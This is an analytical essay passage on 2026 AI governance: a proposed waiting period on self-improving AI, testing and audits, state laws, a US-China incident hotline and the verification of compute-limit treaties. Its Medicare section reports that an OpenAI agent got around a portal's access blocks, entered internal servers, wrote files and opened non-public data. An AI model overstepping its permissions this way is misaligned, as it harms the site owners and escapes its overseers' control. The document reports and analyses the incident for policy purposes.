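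The 14-day waiting period is the newest idea. Amodei wants to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems repeatedly improve their own design and training and build their successors without human involvement. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* compares the wait to a control rod, which slows the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor. During the wait, Anthropic's researchers can study the new model, and if they find it safe for internal use, they may use it for security and safety work.

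A simple calculation suggests why Anthropic might accept a 14-day wait on its own but want a law for 60 days or more. Suppose a new model makes research 30% faster than the old one did. A company that waits 14 days before using it loses about four days of progress compared with a rival that starts at once. It would lose 18 days by waiting 60 days and 27 by waiting 90, and the loss would recur with every major model. If all the leading developers waited, none would fall behind the others by waiting.

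The security measures depend less on what rivals do. Anthropic now requires its staff to use tightly restricted computing clusters for the most sensitive training. La Nación reports that the company has fixed more than 18,000 internal vulnerabilities and that the training delay did not follow any security incident. Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work, and it is now moving more than 100 others. These people are no longer making Claude more capable, so even this work makes it harder for Anthropic to compete.

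Amodei also wants to leave states free to pass stricter rules in most areas. The Trump administration disagrees and wants a light federal law to override state AI laws. Amodei would also keep ordinary liability, so a company that complied with every AI rule could still owe damages for carelessness. Democrats take control of Congress in January, which may improve the prospects of the law Amodei wants, but President Trump could veto it.

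Mowshowitz supports the proposals but doubts that the first two principles would have enough "teeth". He can't see how to specify a risk report that a determined company couldn't easily game. The leading laboratories already test their models, and an audit achieves little if nobody has to act on the result. Amodei's plan would partly address this by letting officials stop a model, but they would still have to decide how much risk is acceptable, which neither the five principles nor the accord settles.

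### Who should do the checking

Self-policing is faster than legislation. METR was working inside Anthropic about a month after Amodei promised it, whereas New York's law will take effect 18 months after the legislature first passed it. Developers also understand their own systems best and can change a safeguard overnight when it fails. Amodei argues that competition can spread good practice as well as bad. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which Anthropic policies attracted them, and says those companies almost always become more interested in the policies.

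Altman's quick response to Amodei's pledge supports this argument, but what OpenAI delivered two months later counts against it, because no outsider could hold Altman to what he had said. Imitation may improve a company that already takes safety seriously, but it has the least effect on a company that doesn't care about its reputation for safety, which is where the danger is greatest. Amodei himself wrote that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution".

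Supporters of a middle course would leave the technical work to companies and specialist evaluators, and have the government make sure it is done honestly. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, defends SB 53 on these grounds. It argues that policymakers may entrench bad rules if they act too early, but may leave the public exposed if they wait. A law that makes companies disclose evidence and lets public bodies verify it gives legislators better information for the next law. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) also favours mandatory transparency as a starting point, because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can.

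Private evaluators can also pay for scarce experts and compare several companies from the inside. But very few organisations can do this work, and METR already assesses both Anthropic and OpenAI. The companies can also tempt evaluators with money. OpenAI reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion before making it one of its assessors, and Goodfire turned the offer down. An evaluator that needs a company's goodwill for its next contract may soften a finding without being asked. A government could reduce this problem by accrediting evaluators, assigning them to companies and paying them from a compulsory levy, much as it does with bank examiners.

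Only a public authority can force an unwilling company to comply, and voters can at least remove the politicians responsible for that authority. According to CGTN (2026), Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for AI safety, welcomed the voluntary testing framework in June but said the government must be able to block releases that pose unacceptable national security risks. The export order against Anthropic that month shows why a law granting this power should also include published criteria and an appeals process. A regulator would also have to compete with the companies it regulates to hire people who understand frontier models.

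Amodei's plan combines these approaches by letting private specialists do the testing while officials decide whether a model goes ahead. This seems the most sensible division, as long as the companies do not choose their own testers.

Critics also say that the leading companies are writing their own rules, and there is some evidence for this. CSIS found that the strictest state proposals failed, while modest ones that matched what companies already did became law. California's governor vetoed a 2024 bill that would have required developers to be able to shut their models down, and none of the newer state bills CSIS examined in California, New York, Illinois and Michigan contains that requirement. OpenAI has endorsed the state laws as the basis of a national standard, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. One of the Carnegie report's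 contributors also now works at Anthropic and one of its advisers at OpenAI, though both finished their work on the report before moving.

These laws fit poorly with the usual suspicion that big companies want rules their small competitors can't afford. The heaviest duties start at $500 million in revenue, and a compulsory waiting period would most hurt whichever company had the best model. Incumbents seem to have gained more from what legislators left out. California and New York dropped compulsory audits, and neither state can stop a model's release.

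## Harm across borders: the Australian Medicare breach and dealings between the US and China

American state laws and the White House Accord mainly concern what developers do at home. On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into a website of the Australian government, which found out 84 days later from an email. Australia is a close American ally and the damage was slight, so the delay did not cause a break in relations. Between the United States and China, a similar break-in could look like an attack, and the two governments have only begun to arrange how to warn each other.

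### The break-in at Medicare

In an internal OpenAI test, an agent had to research public spending on medicines. The statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's universal health insurance scheme, blocked some of its requests. TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* reports that the agent got around the restrictions, entered the infrastructure behind the public site, wrote files to an internal server and opened non-public files. Jose and Thomas (2026), in *Albanese calls OpenAI agent’s Medicare breach ‘unacceptable’*, quote the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, as saying that the agent "didn't accept no for an answer", and describe the break-in as possibly the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website.

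The portal holds national statistics on healthcare use but no individual claims, bank details or medical histories. According to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*, the agent saw unpublished aggregate figures and internal file names. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records. The agent may also have affected a national health statistics agency, the Victorian health department and a crime statistics bureau in New South Wales, though the government had not confirmed this as of September.

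| Date in 2026 | What happened | Days since the break-in |
|---|---|---|
| 18 June | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| 11 August | OpenAI discovers the break-in while looking for misaligned behaviour by its models | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency responsible for the portal | 84 |
| 15 September | Services Australia tells the Australian Signals Directorate, the national cyber intelligence agency | 89 |
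| 24 September | Albanese announces the break-in | 98 |

OpenAI sent its email to a public inbox that researchers normally use to report software flaws. It said it had spent the month after the discovery "validating and investigating the facts", that its models had taken actions it did not intend, and that it was giving the affected organisations technical information. Albanese complained to Sam Altman about the delay and the way OpenAI had given notice.

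Australia set up a task force to examine whether anyone had broken the law, whether to involve the police, and whether existing law is suited to capable AI agents. It is also checking the government's own network security, which seems reasonable because Australia's systems had failed to detect the intruder.

### What OpenAI could have done alone

OpenAI could have shortened most of this delay without anyone's consent. A first warning can simply give the date, the server involved and the internet addresses the agent used, and promise more once staff have checked the details. If OpenAI had allowed itself three days to send one, Services Australia would have heard by 14 August. Early warnings will sometimes be wrong, and an agency that receives too many may stop reading them carefully. But a false alarm takes a few hours to check, whereas an intruder that has written files to a server may have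 left something harmful behind.

A developer can also keep a list of whom to contact in each country. OpenAI could have written to the Signals Directorate directly and saved five days. Many governments publish an emergency contact for cyber incidents, so compiling the list would take little effort.

Better still, OpenAI could have kept the agent away from the portal. A developer can test research skills on saved copies of websites, or run a separate program that stops any agent that keeps trying after a site has denied it access. This restricts agents less than cutting off internet access, as Anthropic did for its internal evaluations in October. But the program has to recognise when access has been denied, and sites also deny access for harmless reasons such as heavy traffic.

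All these steps remain useful even if rivals ignore them, but they would not protect Australia from other companies' agents. Jose and Thomas note that Anthropic, Google and Meta have disclosed incidents of their own.

### What needs a government

A law can set a deadline for telling the victim. The deadlines in California and New York are for reports to state officials, who have no general duty to pass them on to the Australian government. California's law also may not cover a break-in that injures nobody. Australia could require companies to notify the victim of such break-ins. A 72-hour limit, counted from discovery, would have cut the 84-day delay by 27 days. It would not have shortened the first 54 days, when the company had not yet noticed the break-in.

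The duty would be harder to enforce than to write. OpenAI is an American company, and Australia has influence over it mainly because it does business there. A court could fine the company, or a government could restrict that business. Australia would have much less influence over a developer with no customers or staff in the country.

Existing criminal law may not fit well either. Maurice Chiodo, a mathematician at Cambridge University's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, argued that policymakers should consider enforcing laws against unauthorised intrusion before they write new ones. But such offences usually depend on what a person knew and intended, and nobody at OpenAI seems to have wanted the agent to break in. Prosecutors might have to show that the company was reckless, if the law allows a conviction on that basis.

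Investigators also need evidence from abroad, because the best record of what the agent did is on OpenAI's computers. So far the company is sharing technical information voluntarily. If it stopped, Australian police could ask the American authorities to obtain the records under a treaty between the two countries, but that can take months. A government on bad terms with the United States could expect less help.

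### The hotline between Washington and Beijing

An agent in a Chinese power company's network would be much more dangerous. The company's engineers would see a skilled intruder using American IP addresses, and they might find no evidence that it came from a botched test. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes the researcher Christopher LaRoche, who wrote that it is unclear how either government would assure the other that it was not attacking deliberately.

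Presidents Trump and Xi took a first step in late September, during Xi's state visit to Washington. Official talks on AI safety had stopped for two years, according to Jewish World Review. American and Chinese negotiators resumed them shortly before the visit. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described the exchanges as "candid, in-depth and constructive".

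The White House then announced a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents and a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, as The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) reports. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) compares the Chinese and American texts, which are nearly identical except that Beijing writes "AI" where the White House writes "SI", for super intelligence. The two governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026).

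The obvious precedent for the new US-China channel on AI incidents is the link that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis had shown how slowly their messages travelled. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that either side should be able to send prompt warnings about serious incidents involving its own models. The channel still lacks most of the details that would make it useful. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement of who would staff it or what would happen after an alert. Stephen Wu, who runs an investment fund, asked whether an "incident" meant a stolen model, a break-in by AI or a market crash.

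Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said they agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. In Realitatea's *Trump a dezvăluit ce a discutat cu Xi Jinping între patru ochi*, Trump said both wanted at least minimal safeguards on the technology, but when an interviewer asked what these would be, he said they had not gone into definitions. By early December neither government appeared to have announced that the hotline was working.

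Even with a working hotline, a government can pass on only what it knows. If OpenAI's agent had entered a Chinese portal in June and the company had kept to the same timetable, an American official could have used the hotline within seconds of hearing from OpenAI and still been almost three months late. The hotline therefore depends on developers monitoring their agents and reporting quickly to their own governments.

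The other side also needs a reason to believe the message, because a state that had ordered an attack could blame a runaway agent. The agent's records would make the explanation more convincing but might also reveal how the model works or what other weaknesses the agent had found.

### How far Amodei wants to go

A hotline deals with accidents after they happen. In the third step of his September plan for slowing AI development, Amodei asks democratic governments to coordinate with authoritarian ones as far as possible, while taking seriously how hard it is to verify compliance. The New Indian Express's *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* describes four levels of ambition. The lowest is a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons, the third is a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and the highest is a full pause.

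Agreement is easier at the bottom of this scale, because neither government wants terrorists to have biological weapons and neither gains much if the other fails to stop them. At the top, a government that cheats might gain a decisive lead. Amodei seems to regard a pause as remote, since he wrote in November that stopping or pausing AI development was infeasible and undesirable. In the same essay, he welcomed the hotline and said the United States should pursue coordination with China while keeping its export controls.

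Beijing's reaction to the September essay was mostly hostile. According to CoinGape's *China Slams Anthropic CEO’s AI Slowdown Plan as “Cold War Playbook”*, the state-backed Global Times called the plan a "Cold War playbook", and Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University linked it to commercial pressure from cheap Chinese models. China's foreign ministry asked for an "open, inclusive" approach and an end to "fear-mongering and confrontation".

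Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development* quotes a China Daily commentary that compared the American companies' alliance to a club that writes its membership rules before announcing the guest list. But the commentary also called for the two countries to cooperate on risks that neither could manage alone, and Chinese standards officials have warned that AI may go beyond human control. Beijing seems to object more to Amodei's terms than to discussing AI risk.

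Trump rejected a slowdown outright, saying "whoever wins AI wins". Shortly before the September summit, he wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed, according to Mint's *US-China set up SI Dialogue to discuss AI incidents*. Xi, however, spoke of keeping the technology under human control.

The Center for American Progress had urged both sides to use the September talks to discuss loss of control and ways to moderate the speed of development. Bessent's more modest aim for November was to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in command. Gilad Abiri, writing in the Chinese magazine Caixin, likewise proposed that the governments next discuss what developers must do before releasing a system. The two governments could probably make progress on these subjects, but Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told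 The Straits Times that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

Aditya Sinha, writing in the New Indian Express, sees a tension in asking the United States to both slow down and widen its lead. He cites a model of a two-player race by researchers from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute. In the model, the outcome depends on the gap between the players, the size of the winner's advantage, the cost of losing control, and uncertainty about whether the prize exists. Both players may pause, both may race, or each may prefer to pause but fear that the other will cheat. The leader may also pause while the laggard sprints to catch up, and Sinha thinks Amodei's plan assumes this case.

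In the model, the laggard stops sprinting when it comes to believe a catastrophe would harm it more, but not when its supply of chips is reduced. If the model is right, showing Beijing evidence of dangerous incidents may do more to bring about an agreement than tighter export controls. The controls could still give the United States room to slow down, as Amodei argues, but they also make it harder to persuade Beijing that the evidence is offered in good faith.

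### Missiles, bomb tests and training runs

Neither government will keep a burdensome promise for long if it can't tell whether the other is keeping its promise. Amodei offers the American–Soviet missile agreements known as SALT as a model for his speed limit. The first, in 1972, capped launchers for long-range missiles, which each side could count in satellite photographs of the other's territory.

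The Partial Test Ban Treaty of August 1963 prohibited nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, where distant instruments could detect them. It left out underground tests because their tremors were hard to distinguish from earthquakes, and the United States and the Soviet Union could not agree on how many inspections to allow at suspicious sites. The United States wanted at least seven a year, and the Soviet Union would accept at most three.

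| What an agreement might limit | Can outsiders see it? | What checking requires |
|---|---|---|
| Missile launchers | Yes | Satellite photographs |
| Nuclear tests in the atmosphere | Yes | Instruments that detect the blast and its debris |
| Underground nuclear tests in 1963 | Partly | Visits to the site |
| Large data centres | Mostly | Satellite photographs, electricity records |
| Training runs | Hardly | Inspectors or monitoring devices inside the data centre |
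| Speed of AI research | No | Access to the developer's work, and an agreed way to measure it |

A large AI data centre is easy to spot by its buildings, power lines and cooling equipment, but these don't show what its chips are computing. Sinha observes that a data centre training a new model looks the same from outside as one answering questions about recipes.

An inspector inside the building could learn more. Pre-training keeps thousands of chips exchanging data for weeks, whereas answering a customer occupies a few chips for a few seconds. Reinforcement learning is harder to recognise, because the model spends much of the run attempting problems, which looks much like serving customers.

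A country could hide a large training run by diverting a small share of its chips. Suppose it has a million chips like Nvidia's H100, each doing 400 trillion useful operations a second during training. If it secretly diverted 5% of them, those 50,000 chips could complete a run of 10²⁶ operations, the size at which California's law starts to apply, in about two months. The country's electricity use might not change noticeably, because the chips were already busy.

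A limit on the speed of self-improvement would be even harder to verify. This autumn METR and Anthropic were unsure whether Anthropic's research was moving at twice its normal rate, even though they had the company's figures. An inspector from a rival state would get much less cooperation.

### A treaty that counts computing

A draft treaty from November 2025 limits the computing used in training, which avoids measuring abilities or research speed. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a hundredth of California's threshold, and developers would have to report runs above 10²² in advance. Any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s would have to be in a declared facility that inspectors can monitor.

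At the speed assumed above, 16 chips would take about five years to reach the banned size, so a small hidden cluster would be a minor danger. The 50,000 diverted chips would reach it in 14 hours. Annual visits would be too infrequent to prevent that, so inspectors would need to monitor large facilities almost continuously.

The draft would therefore have an international technical body track AI chips and check how their owners use them. Inspectors could also visit places where they suspected undeclared work. Countries would also have to find the chips already sold, including those that smugglers have hidden, which is harder than tracking new ones.

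Controlling chips would not be enough, because better algorithms could let a country train a dangerous model below the limit. The draft treaty would therefore also prohibit research that advances towards general AI or makes compliance harder to verify. A government can hide a research group much more easily than a data centre, so inspectors would have to rely partly on interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence.

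The drafters admit that the treaty would have serious drawbacks. Countries would give up useful abilities, the United States would lose its lead, industry and financial markets would suffer, and inspections might leak secrets. The controls could also help authoritarian governments, though the drafters think the present course is riskier in that respect too. Today's frontier models already far exceed the limit, so the treaty would halt progress at the frontier, whereas Amodei wants to slow it. A government will accept such terms only if it believes superintelligence is extremely dangerous, and Trump has publicly said the opposite.

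Treaties also take time. *The scramble getting in position to pace the frontier* points out that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty took three years to negotiate, but predicts something closer to the Cuban missile crisis, in which leaders reached a deal quickly under pressure. Some advocates would start with a rough interim agreement and develop better means of verification while it is in force. But each side could read vague terms in its own favour and accuse the other of cheating, which might make the full treaty harder to negotiate.

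Wider forums have produced few binding rules. The principles the G20 endorsed in 2019 call for AI to be transparent, secure and accountable, but they are voluntary and provide for no inspections. Toda Peace Institute's *the limits of a coalition of democracies* proposes a United Nations process on verifying frontier AI, in which the states most exposed to biological and cyber risks would help set the standards. Australia would have a good claim to take part, because it had no say over the test that sent an agent into its server.

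A group of world leaders proposed controls on AI in September without the United States or China, according to a headline in UNN's *China and the US will open an "AI communication channel"*. Almost all the models that most need inspection under such controls come from those two countries. Trump and Xi are due to meet again this month at the G20 summit in Miami.

### Whether companies and researchers can move first

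Companies and researchers do not have to wait for any of this. An engineer at OpenAI could publish a way to detect escaping agents, and one at Zhipu could use it the next day. A Chinese developer also has good reason to keep its agents out of other people's computers. Developers in both countries could adopt the same form for incident reports, and researchers could agree on how to test whether a model obeys a refusal.

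Nuclear test detection also offers a precedent for experts agreeing before governments do. In the summer of 1958, scientists from East and West met in Geneva and took less than two months to design a system for detecting nuclear tests, with 160 to 170 monitoring stations on land. Their governments took another five years to sign a test ban, which still excluded underground tests. The case for starting with technical cooperation is that diplomats will need workable methods whenever they decide to act.

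But the scientists in Geneva were there because their governments had sent them. AI developers have less freedom than they may seem to. American companies accuse Chinese ones of copying their models, and Anthropic refuses to serve companies under Chinese control. Giving a Chinese laboratory details of a dangerous failure could require an export licence if those details count as controlled technology. Even at home, the industry needs political support. Sinha reports that a proposed self-regulatory body collapsed in August after the heads of Meta, Nvidia and SpaceXAI phoned the president.

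A private agreement also cannot bind a government. If Anthropic and Alibaba agreed to limit their training runs, the US or Chinese government could still start a secret project or order its company to ignore the agreement. The companies could not inspect each other's data centres without official permission, and their agreement would raise the same antitrust problem as one between American rivals.

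This reply is convincing about limits on development, but much less so about safety methods that developers are willing to publish. Governments have to be involved from the start in incidents that might look like attacks, because Beijing could not learn from an OpenAI message whether the American military had a part in them.
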